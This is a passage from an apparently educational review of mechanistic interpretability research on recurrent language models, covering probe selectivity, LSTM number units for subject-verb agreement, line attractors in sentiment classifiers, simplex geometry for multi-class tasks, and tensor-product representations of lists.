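They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read the text in both directions:

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
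| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 units predicts random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe even reached 96.3% on an LSTM with random weights that received ELMo's word vectors as input.

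Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because each word's identity is easier to read from that layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to using Hewitt and Liang's control task. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best solution is a memorised list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, about 20 points below its score on the real one. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although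 other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether random labels ensure that only the probe can have learned the task. A state that identifies the current word already supplies much of what the probe needs.

Control tasks remain in use, and Barez and colleagues include them in their 2026 survey. Researchers now also adapt them to test for particular shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies two large language models, a probe could have scored well just by detecting how far along in the reasoning a state came from. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control.

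Whether a network uses the information a probe finds is still a matter for interventions.

### Two number units and a syntax unit

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) searched Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM for units that subject-verb agreement depends on. They generated sentences from fixed patterns, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn while the network ran, and measured its accuracy again.

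Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, stood out. The table shows accuracies in percent, with a dash where the drop was below 10%.

| Example | Full network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
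| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Removing unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and removing unit 988 did so only when it was singular. No other unit's removal consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the sentences with attractors. On natural text, using Linzen and colleagues' sentences, removing unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%.

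The gates of these units show how they store number. In "the boy near the cars greets", the singular unit goes through three stages:

- At "boy", the forget gate is low, which clears the old value, and the input gate is open, which lets in a strongly negative new value.
- From there to "cars", the forget gate stays near 1. The input gate, which does not close completely until one word after "boy", is near 0 by the time the network reads "cars". The attractor therefore hardly changes the stored value.
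- Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the value reaches the readout. The unit's weights to singular verb forms are negative, and a negative value times a negative weight raises the score of "greets".

The plural unit works the same way for plural subjects.

The network still handles short sentences after both ablations because other units also carry number. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to read number from the states of all units except the two number units at the subject, then tested it on later words in sentences with an attractor. The probe worked until just before the attractor, then was almost always wrong. These units had evidently switched to the number of the most recent noun, which may also explain why Giulianelli and colleagues' probes fell below chance after an attractor. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units. Removing them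 reduced accuracy on easy sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did.

The long-range units need a signal that the verb is still to come. To find its source, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model on all the units to predict how deeply each word is nested in its sentence's structure. The model explained 85% of the variance. Unit 1150, which has one of the largest weights, rises between the subject and its verb and drops sharply after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between.

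Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the two number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for incoming connections, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below that average. While unit 1150 is positive, these weights push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves a stored number. After the verb the unit turns negative, and the same weights make it easier to store a new number.

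The evidence that agreement depends on unit 1150 is weaker than the evidence that it depends on the number units. Removing the syntax units as a group made agreement across an attractor worse, but that group also contained units with no clear pattern. The search through all 1,300 units included unit 1150, and removing it alone did not have the same effect as removing a number unit. Other units may also help to control the gates, and setting unit 1150 to zero removes its influence on the gates without reversing it.

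### Predicting where the network will fail

If the network has only one long-range store for number, it should fail when it needs to hold two numbers at once. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) derived a prediction for sentences such as "The son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids". The number units hold the number of "son" until "avoids", so only the short-range units can carry the number of "girl", and they switch to plural at "fathers". The network should therefore get "avoids" right and "loves" wrong.

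Someone who didn't know the mechanism would naturally guess the reverse, that "avoids" is the harder verb, because "son" and "avoids" are further apart than "girl" and "loves" and have more nouns between them.

For the predicted failure to occur, both subjects' verbs must still be to come at the same point in the sentence, and other words must separate the inner subject from its verb. In "The son that the boy observes avoids", "boy" and "observes" are adjacent, so the short-range units might be enough. Lakretz and colleagues made no prediction for that inner verb.

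They ran the test in Italian, in which Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM handles nested sentences better. They trained 19 more networks that differed from the published one only in their random starting weights. In all 20 networks, removing fewer than four units reduced accuracy to chance for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and 19 of them showed the same gate behaviour as the English network. But in the published Italian network, one unit stores both numbers, using positive values for plural and negative values for singular. Removing it lowered accuracy on the same type of sentence only from 94% to 75%, because other units also contribute. A few units also carried grammatical gender in the same way.

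Lakretz and colleagues then tested 61 Italian-speaking students on the same types of sentence. The students read each sentence one word at a time and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. The table covers sentences whose two subjects differ in number, and the analysis focuses on plural attractors.

| Sentence type | Verb | Prediction for the LSTM | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clause after the other | second | good | almost no errors | few errors |
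| Nested, inner subject next to its verb | outer | good | better than chance | fewer errors than on the inner verb |
| Nested, inner subject next to its verb | inner | none | many errors, but better than chance | more errors than on the outer verb |
| Nested, inner subject apart from its verb | outer | good | better than chance | fewer errors than on the inner verb |
| Nested, inner subject apart from its verb | inner | poor | worse than chance | slightly better than chance |

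The LSTM failed where Lakretz and colleagues had predicted, though they did not predict how high the error rate would be. It usually gave the inner verb the outer subject's number, which the long-range units were storing, and so it scored below chance. A network that had simply lost the number of "girl" would have been right about half the time.

The mechanism predicted people's errors less reliably. As Lakretz and colleagues had predicted, the students made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. If people used the same mechanism, separating the inner subject from its verb should have increased this difference, but it did not do so significantly. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people may be able to keep track of two grammatical numbers at once but not three, which their experiment did not test.

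### A default number

Ablation identifies units that matter, but it does not trace a prediction back to particular words. Contextual decomposition, a method introduced in *Beyond Word Importance* (2018), does this for LSTMs. The researcher chooses some words, for example the subject, and splits the state at every step into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the contribution of the chosen words and $\gamma_t$ is everything else. The cell is split the same way. The readout scores are then $s = V\beta_t + V\gamma_t + c$, so $V\beta_t$ is the chosen words' contribution to the score of each verb form.

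Multiplying by a matrix keeps the two parts separate, but tanh mixes them. The method therefore averages each part's contribution over the two orders in which the parts can be added. If the parts add 2 and 1 to the input of a tanh, the output is $\tanh(3) = 0.995$. The first part contributes $\tanh(2) = 0.964$ if it is added first and $\tanh(3) - \tanh(1) = 0.233$ if it is added second, for an average of 0.60. The other part contributes the remaining 0.40.

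Multiplying a gate by a value also produces terms that involve both parts. The original method assigns these terms to $\gamma_t$. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that the decomposition therefore only approximates the effect of a word.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, generalised the method and applied it to number and gender. They found that singular and masculine are defaults built into the language model's weights, and that the number and gender of the words themselves matter mainly when the phrase is plural or feminine. On this account, the network can predict a singular verb without much evidence from a singular subject, but it needs a signal from the subject to predict a plural verb.

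The ablations in the Italian networks support the idea that singular is the default number. When Lakretz and colleagues removed more and more of the important units, average accuracy on plural subjects with singular attractors fell to about 10%, so the networks nearly always chose the singular verb. Accuracy on singular subjects with plural attractors fell less. The same experiments showed no default for gender.

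The English results are less clear. Removing the plural unit lowered accuracy by more than 20 points on "the boys near the cars greet", while removing the singular unit made little difference on "the boy near the car greets", as expected if the network defaults to the singular. But the singular unit was essential in "the boy near the cars greets", so any default is too weak to outweigh a plural attractor. The full network also made more errors on this sentence type than on "the boys near the car greet". Lakretz and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that this was because plural verb forms are more frequent in English, which would bias the network towards the plural.

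## How networks add up sentiment as they read a review

To track whether a subject is singular or plural, an LSTM can store one value at the subject and replace it after the verb. Sentiment has to be added up, because a review may praise the food at the start and complain about the bill at the end. The network therefore needs a running total that it can raise or lower a little at a time and keep through long stretches of neutral words.

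To find out how trained networks do this, researchers have treated the update map as a dynamical system, a rule that moves a point, here the hidden state, through space step by step. They look for places where the state comes to rest and study how it moves nearby, rather than interpreting single units.

### Finding the points where the state stands still

The method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update map leaves unchanged while the input is constant. For text, researchers usually set the input to zero, so that $h^* = F(h^*, 0)$. They search for such points with the function

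$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

which is half the squared distance that the state would move in one step. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. A computer starts from some state and shifts it gradually in the direction that lowers $q$. This resembles training, except that the weights stay the same and the state changes.

Sussillo and Barak repeated the search from many states that the network had visited while doing its task. The simpler method of running the network without input until it settles finds only attractors, the stable fixed points to which nearby states return. It misses saddle points, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few. In a network of 1,000 units that stored three bits, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles with one unstable direction.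 When Sussillo and Barak gradually strengthened an input that flips a bit, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle until it crossed to the other attractor. The other two fixed points had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

Sussillo and Barak also accept slow points, where $q$ is small but not zero. A network that reads a 175-word review needs to keep its total for only 175 steps, so a drift that takes thousands of steps does no harm. The studies below count slow points as fixed points.

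### Eigenvalues and memory times

Close to a fixed point, the update map is approximately linear. Its behaviour there depends on two Jacobians, which are matrices of first derivatives. The entry of $J_{rec}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which unit $i$ of the new state changes with unit $j$ of the old state, and $J_{inp}$ does the same for the input. If $\Delta h_t = h_t - h^*$ is the distance from the fixed point, then

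$$\Delta h_t \approx J_{rec}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J_{inp}\,x_t$$

This is a linear recurrence, so each word adds its own term to the final state. A word $x$ that comes $k$ tokens before the end adds $J_{rec}^k J_{inp}\, x$.

Along an eigenvector of $J_{rec}$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the displacement by $\lambda$, so $k$ steps multiply it by $\lambda^k$. The displacement grows if $|\lambda|$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. To turn the eigenvalue into a memory time $\tau$, we write the same decay as an exponential:

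$$|\lambda|^k = e^{-k/\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln|\lambda| = -\frac{1}{\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \frac{1}{|\ln|\lambda||}$$

The last step uses the absolute value so that $\tau$ is positive for growing displacements too. After $\tau$ tokens, about 37% of a shrinking displacement remains. In a review of 175 words, the first word's effect has to survive 174 further updates:

| Eigenvalue | Memory time in tokens | First word's effect left at the end |
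|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 84% |
| 0.99 | about 99 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | practically none |

In the two-letter network with two units, $W$ is the Jacobian wherever the ReLU leaves both units unchanged. Its eigenvalues have an absolute value of 0.71, which gives a memory time of just under three tokens, too short to add up sentiment over a review.

To store a running total, a network needs an eigenvalue very close to 1. If the eigenvalue is exactly 1 in the linear approximation, a displacement along its eigenvector neither grows nor shrinks, so the fixed point has other fixed points on either side, and together they form a line. If all the other eigenvalues are well below 1, a state that leaves the line soon returns to it, and the line is called a line attractor. The position along the line can then store the total.

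### What enters the memory and where it goes

The direction in which a word pushes the state need not be the direction in which the network stores the word's effect. A made-up linear network with two units shows the difference. Its Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Good" adds (0, 1) to the state, "bad" adds (0, −1), and neutral words add nothing. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, and every state of the form $(c, 0)$ is a fixed point. If the network starts at zero and reads "good" followed by neutral words, the effect of "good" moves from unit 2 to unit 1, and the states are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.75, 0.25), (0.875, 0.125) and so on towards (1, 0).

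The right eigenvector $r$ satisfies $Jr = \lambda r$. For the eigenvalue 1 it is (1, 0), the direction in which the network stores the total. The left eigenvector $\ell$ satisfies $\ell^\top J = \lambda \ell^\top$. For the same eigenvalue it is (1, 1), and it determines how much of a push enters the memory. Its dot product with the push of "good" is $1 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$. A word that pushed the state by (1, −1) would give $1 - 1 = 0$, so it would leave no lasting trace even though it pushes the unit that holds the total.

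In a larger network, the part of a word's effect that lasts longest is

$$r_1\,\lambda_1^k\,\left(\ell_1^\top J_{inp}\,x\right)$$

where the index 1 marks the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. The term in brackets is a single number, the amount that the word $x$ adds to the total.

### The line attractor and its four predictions

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to networks that label reviews as positive or negative. The networks used four architectures: the LSTM, the GRU, the Elman network and the update-gate RNN, which has a single gate. The reviews came from Yelp, IMDB and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the analysis covers the best network for each combination of architecture and dataset. Unlike the network with the sentiment neuron,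 these networks were trained only to predict sentiment labels.

Their main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions in its state space accounted for about 90% of the variation among the states it visited, whereas the states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more. During a review, the state began near the middle and moved in small steps towards one of two ends. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected a line attractor and derived four predictions from this idea:

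1. The fixed points should lie along a line that runs in the direction of the readout weights. The search found about 500 points with $q$ below $10^{-8}$ for each architecture. They lay along a slightly curved line in the expected direction.
2. Without input, the state should quickly move to the nearest fixed point and stay there. From randomly chosen starting states, the movement per step dropped to almost zero within a few steps. The longest memory time was around 1,000 tokens and the next two were around 100, while nearly all the rest were much shorter. The average Yelp review has about 175 words.
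3. Near each fixed point, positive and negative words should push the state in different directions. The pushes $J_{inp}x$ were roughly opposite for the two groups, and much smaller for neutral words.
4. The network should store these pushes along the line. The left eigenvector gave positive and negative words values of opposite sign and neutral words values near zero, and the right eigenvector ran along the line much more closely than random vectors did.

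Stable fixed points are weak evidence for the second prediction, because untrained networks can have them too. In a GRU whose weights are all zero, both gates are at 0.5 and the candidate value is 0, so the state halves at every step and zero is a stable fixed point. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), which studies a recurrent image classifier called the Continuous Thought Machine, reports that all the fixed points of the untrained network were stable. The median absolute value of the largest eigenvalue at these points was only 0.05. The review classifiers' memory time of 1,000 tokens is therefore stronger evidence than the stability of their fixed points.

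All four predictions concern the inside of the network, but the line attractor also has implications for the network's behaviour. It implies that each word adds a roughly fixed amount to the total, wherever it occurs in the review. The network should therefore classify a review by weighing its positive words against its negative ones, regardless of word order.

### How much of the behaviour the line explains

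To measure the error of the linear approximation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed each next state twice, once with the full LSTM and once with the Jacobians at the nearest fixed point. The two states differed by about 10% after one step. These errors accumulated over many steps, so the linearised network classified reviews much less accurately than the LSTM. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, which suggests that the loss of accuracy came mainly from the approximation rather than from the limits of linear models.

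The mechanism was also not quite universal. The Elman network trained on Yelp reviews arrived at another solution, with an unstable oscillation.

Another difficulty is that a much simpler model, a bag-of-words classifier, is nearly as accurate as the networks. It gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in the review, ignoring their order. The table shows accuracies in percent.

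| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Elman | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update-gate | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words classifier is more accurate than all four networks. On Yelp, it misclassifies 6.63% of the reviews and the GRU misclassifies 4.16%. Because there are only two labels, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they agree on at least 89% of the reviews. One could therefore predict most of the GRU's answers by adding up word weights, without looking inside the network. The line attractor explains how the network does this addition, but on most reviews, knowing about it doesn't improve the prediction.

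The gated networks' advantage of about two percentage points on Yelp must come from something that word weights don't capture. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that it came from how the networks handle phrases such as "not bad".

### How "not" and "extremely" change the next word

In a linear system, the effects of words add up. "Good" would raise the total by the same amount after "not" as after "the", so a linear network cannot reverse the meaning of "good" in "not good". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, first tested whether word order affects the trained networks' accuracy by shuffling the words of each Yelp test review. The GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, to around the level of the bag-of-words classifier, and the other gated networks lost about as much. The Elman network, which was no more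 accurate than the bag-of-words classifier to begin with, was unaffected.

To see how a network might handle such words, they invented a small language. Ordinary words are worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. They trained a GRU to output the running total after each word, and it developed a line attractor. Words with a value moved its state along the line, while "extremely" and "not" pushed it off the line. The state stayed off the line for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not", and during those steps words had a different effect than usual.

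A simplified version needs only one number, $m$, for the position to the side of the line. Suppose a word of value $v$ changes the total by

$$(1 + m)\,v$$

On the line, $m$ is 0 and "good" adds 1. If "extremely" sets $m$ to 1, "good" adds 2 and "bad" subtracts 2. If "not" sets $m$ to −2, "good" subtracts 1 and "bad" adds 1. A linear system cannot compute the product of $m$ and $v$.

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo had no list of words that act this way in real reviews, so they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed $J_{inp}$ in the GRU trained on Yelp. Most changed it very little. Those that changed it a lot included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "zero", "two", "worst" and "poisoning".

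The states that these words produced lay almost entirely in a plane to the side of the line, with two directions accounting for 96.2% of their variation. The states for words like "not" were on one side of the plane and those for words like "extremely" on the other, much like the negative and positive values of $m$. The average memory times in the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 tokens. Even in the slower direction, only a tenth of a modifier's effect remains after ten tokens, although Maheswaranathan and Sussillo write that the effect lasts for tens of tokens. "Zero" and "five" pushed the state only in the direction that decays faster, which strongly influences the effect of "stars". The shorter memory fits phrases like "zero stars", in which the two words are adjacent.

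Maheswaranathan and Sussillo confirmed that the network relies on these directions by removing the sideways part of the state after every word. As they expected, the network no longer responded to modifiers in their example sentences but still added up the other words. Over the whole test set, accuracy fell by about as much as it had after shuffling, while removing the same number of random directions had a negligible effect.

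They found two smaller effects of context. The first words of a review count more than later ones because the GRU's starting state lies off the line, on the same side as "extremely". Moving the starting state out of the plane reduced the number of correct answers on the test set by 68, or 0.17 percentage points. The last words also count more, because part of each word's effect on the readout fades over about 50 tokens, and the review ends before this happens for the last words. Adding 50 blank tokens to every review reduced the number of correct answers by 20.

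Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then built these findings into the bag-of-words classifier. They added 400 modifier words, whose influence decays over the following tokens, and extra weights for words that follow a modifier or appear near the beginning or end of a review. On Yelp, the classifier's accuracy rose from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. On IMDB, it rose from 89.47% to 90.75%, above the new GRU's 89.63% but below the new LSTM's 91.59%.

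The improved classifier shows that modifiers of this kind are enough to roughly match the GRU's accuracy on Yelp. The intervention on the GRU is better evidence that the GRU works the same way, because the classifier learned its weights from the reviews and has about six times as many weights as the original. The accuracy comparison also lacks a classifier with weights for pairs of words, a standard way to handle "not good" without modifiers.

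### More than two classes

With two labels, the network keeps one total. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that a network that sorts news articles into three categories keeps two totals. They had expected three, one for each category.

The reason is the softmax function. Adding the same number $c$ to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged:

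$$\frac{e^{s_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{s_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Only the differences between the scores matter, and $N$ scores have $N - 1$ independent differences. If the network treats all the classes alike, its states should fill a regular simplex, a shape with $N$ corners that are all equally far apart. This is a line segment for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three and a regular tetrahedron for four. The readout vectors should point from the centre to the corners, so the angle $\theta$ between any two of them should satisfy $\cos\theta = -1/(N-1)$, which gives 120 degrees for three classes.

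Aitken and colleagues tested this on artificial texts with one type of evidence word for each class, then on news articles and encyclopaedia entries. In the artificial texts, with up to ten classes, $N - 1$ directions accounted for more than 95% of the variation among the states, and the readout vectors met at the predicted angles. With three categories of news, the fixed points roughly formed a triangle. Two eigenvalues corresponded to memory times at least as long as a typical article, and words such as "football" pushed the state towards the "Sports" corner. With four categories, GRUs and LSTMs formed a tetrahedron, but update-gate RNNs always formed a square.

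Other kinds of labels gave other shapes:

| Task | Dimensions | Shape of the fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ exclusive categories | $N - 1$ | simplex |
| Ratings from one to five stars | 2 | part of a plane |
| Two independent labels | 2 | square |
| Three independent labels, artificial text | 3 | cube |

To predict ratings from one to five stars, the networks used two dimensions, which roughly correspond to how positive a word is and how strong it is. "Horrible" therefore has a different effect from several uses of "poor", and "okay" counts as evidence for three stars. The simplex rule predicts four dimensions because the five ratings are exclusive categories, while treating stars as a finer scale of sentiment predicts one.

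Aitken and colleagues could predict the number of dimensions without examining a network. They made a table of how often each word occurs in the training texts of each class, then used a singular value decomposition to find how many independent directions account for nearly all the variation in the table. They found two for news sorted into three categories and two for reviews rated from one to five stars, the same number as in the networks.

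The number of dimensions a network uses depends on how training is set up as well as on the word counts. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can reduce it. As Aitken and colleagues strengthened the penalty, networks for star ratings went from a plane to a line and then to a single point, and accuracy dropped sharply each time. The networks with a single point had no long memory time left but still did better than chance, which Aitken and colleagues could not explain.

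Stronger regularisation also flattened the tetrahedron for four news categories into a square. The categories can be arranged around a square in three ways. 26 of 30 networks placed "Sports" opposite "Business", and the other four placed it opposite "Sci/Tech". These are the two pairs in which a word that is evidence for one category is most often evidence against the other, so the word statistics also explain how the corners are arranged.

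The rule for independent labels held less well on real text. With three emotion labels for Reddit comments, the fixed points were largely two-dimensional, whereas the rule predicts a three-dimensional cube. Aitken and colleagues suspect this is because few comments in the dataset have more than one of these labels.

### A test with seven intents

*Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) tests the simplex rule on a new task. Its networks read a request to a voice assistant and choose one of seven intents, such as playing music or giving a weather forecast. The seven classes have almost equal numbers of examples, so the rule predicts six dimensions.

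The number of dimensions depended on the size of the hidden state and of the word vectors, and many networks kept their accuracy with fewer than six. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2026), a longer study, reports four dimensions for a GRU and an Elman network with 20 units, and five for an LSTM of the same size.

Seven classes need six dimensions only if they are all to be equally far apart. Otherwise a plane is enough, because seven readout vectors of equal length can fan out in it, and a state far out in the direction of one vector gives that class the highest score. Strong regularisation can't explain why these networks used fewer than six dimensions, since they were trained without it. They were much smaller than those of Aitken and colleagues, with 10 to 20 units instead of 128 or more, and this may have forced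 them to place some classes closer together.

The fixed points were also different. Instead of a continuous surface, the 2024 study found a few separate attractors with saddles between them:

| Network | Units | Attractors | Saddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elman | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| Elman | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 4 |

Even so, the final states formed seven clear clusters, each in the direction of its own readout vector. Some intents therefore have a cluster but no attractor. The network can still classify these intents correctly because most requests are short and it has to answer straight after the last word. Appending blank tokens would be a good test of this account. If the account is right, the state should drift to one of the few attractors, and the network should begin to confuse intents it had told apart.

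The 2026 study adds a set of questions about air travel, in which one of 26 intents makes up almost 74% of the examples. The clusters for rare intents were less distinct in this set. This is consistent with Aitken and colleagues' suspicion about the Reddit comments that the regular shapes depend on balanced training data.

### How general the mechanism is

*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, concludes that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. The review classifiers mostly fit this pattern, but ordinary training may favour one of several possible solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks trained to solve a task differently from a reference network. On a task that requires adding up one of two signals depending on the context,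 the reference network had the eigenvalues near 1 that are typical of a line attractor, and the alternative network did not. A line attractor is therefore a reasonable first guess for a network that adds up evidence, but researchers still have to check for it in each new network.

In linear recurrences this check is easier. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) points out that in such models the eigenvalues are part of the architecture, so there is no need to search for fixed points first. In a Mamba layer, each coordinate of the state has the eigenvalue $e^{\Delta_t a_i}$, and its memory time at a constant step size is

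$$\tau_i = \frac{1}{\Delta_t\,|a_i|}$$

With $a_i = -1$ and a step size of 0.001, the memory time is 1,000 tokens, as in the review LSTM. But the step size depends on the current token, so a single token can make the memory fade sooner. The formula also covers only one layer, and a model with many layers can pass information to the next layer before it fades.

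## How networks store a list in order to repeat it

To repeat a list, a network must store both the items and their positions in its state, whereas a review classifier can get most answers right while ignoring word order. Adding up one fixed vector per item is not enough, because 3, 1, 6 and 6, 1, 3 would give the same sum. The items in these experiments are random, so the network also can't guess one from the others.

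Most of the networks below have an encoder, which reads the list, and a decoder, which starts from the encoder's final hidden state and writes the output one item at a time. That one vector has to contain everything the decoder needs.

### Multiplying items by positions

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described the tensor product code, a general way to store structure in a vector. Each item has a vector $f$ and each position has a vector $r$. The matrix $f r^\top$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $f_i r_j$, represents an item at its position. The code for a list is the sum of these matrices.

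Suppose item A has the vector (1, 2) and item B has (3, 1), while the first position has (1, 0) and the second has (1, 1). The list AB then gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The list BA gives a different matrix, with rows (4, 1) and (3, 2), although the item vectors alone add up to (4, 3) in either order.

To recover the first item, we need a vector $u_1$ whose dot product with the first position vector is 1 and with the second is 0. The vector (1, −1) meets both conditions. Multiplying the matrix for AB by it gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is A. The vector for the second position is (0, 1), which gives (3, 1), or B. This works for every position as long as no position vector is a weighted sum of the others, so the position vectors need at least as many coordinates as there are positions.

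A trained network is unlikely to store its lists in such tidy tables. Researchers therefore add a linear step,

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

where vec writes the entries of the matrix in a single column. The step can rotate, stretch or compress the code to fit the number of units. The formula is still restrictive. If positions count from the left, the state for QMZ minus the state for QS plus the state for VS must equal the state for VMZ, because everything else cancels. A nonlinear network doesn't have to obey this.

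### Replacing the encoder with a formula

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested whether trained networks obey this formula in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. They trained GRUs with 60 units to copy, reverse, interleave or sort lists of up to six digits. (Interleaving takes digits alternately from the left and right ends.) They then adjusted the item vectors, the position vectors, $W$ and $b$ to make the formula match the encoder's final states as closely as possible. Finally, they replaced the encoder with the formula, without further training, and measured how often the decoder still gave the right output.

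The experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as a position. In the list 5, 2, 4, 7, the position of the item 4 can be defined as third from the left, second from the right, both, or between 2 and 7. A fifth scheme gives every item the same position and so ignores order. The table shows the decoder's accuracy in percent, averaged over five networks.

| Task | From the left | From the right | Both | Neighbours | No order |
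|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 28 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 63 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 89 |

A position scheme works if it determines when the decoder will need each item. Counting from the left is nearly enough for copying, and counting from the right is nearly enough for reversing, but interleaving requires both. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order, and the GRUs trained to sort had largely discarded it.

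Sometimes none of the schemes fits well. A network that read and wrote the list in both directions copied 83% of the lists correctly, but no scheme reproduced more than 18%. When McCoy and colleagues paired different kinds of encoders and decoders, the choice of decoder mostly determined which scheme fitted.

They found much less positional structure in networks trained on real sentences. One of these was InferSent, an LSTM trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the formula's vectors replaced InferSent's own, a classifier for that task gave the same answer in 77% of cases with the best position schemes, and in 71% with a scheme that ignored order. No scheme worked well for Skip-thought, an LSTM trained to predict neighbouring sentences. This may be because networks store order only if their training task requires it, as the results for sorting suggest.

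### Editing one item

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the parts of the states separately, because a formula that reproduces whole states might still get their parts wrong. They trained new GRUs on lists of up to six letters. With positions counted from both ends, the formula again replaced the encoder with more than 99% accuracy in copying, reversing and interleaving. The neighbour scheme did worse despite having 729 adjustable position vectors, compared with 21 for the two-ended scheme, so the number of parameters alone does not explain the good fit.

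To change the third letter of a list from Z to U, the researchers subtracted the formula's vector for Z in third position from the GRU's own state and added the formula's vector for U in that position. The decoder then produced the altered list almost every time. The edit changes every unit by a precise amount, so it would be hard to find by looking at single units.

Another test left certain combinations, such as C in third position, out of the data used to fit the formula. If the GRU stored "C in third position" as something unrelated to C elsewhere, the formula could match the $n$ remaining letters to the $n$ remaining places only by chance, with probability $1/n!$ of being right, or one in six for three letters. Its average accuracy was well above chance on lists with several new combinations, although some runs varied a lot. The GRUs evidently combine letters and positions by a general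 rule.

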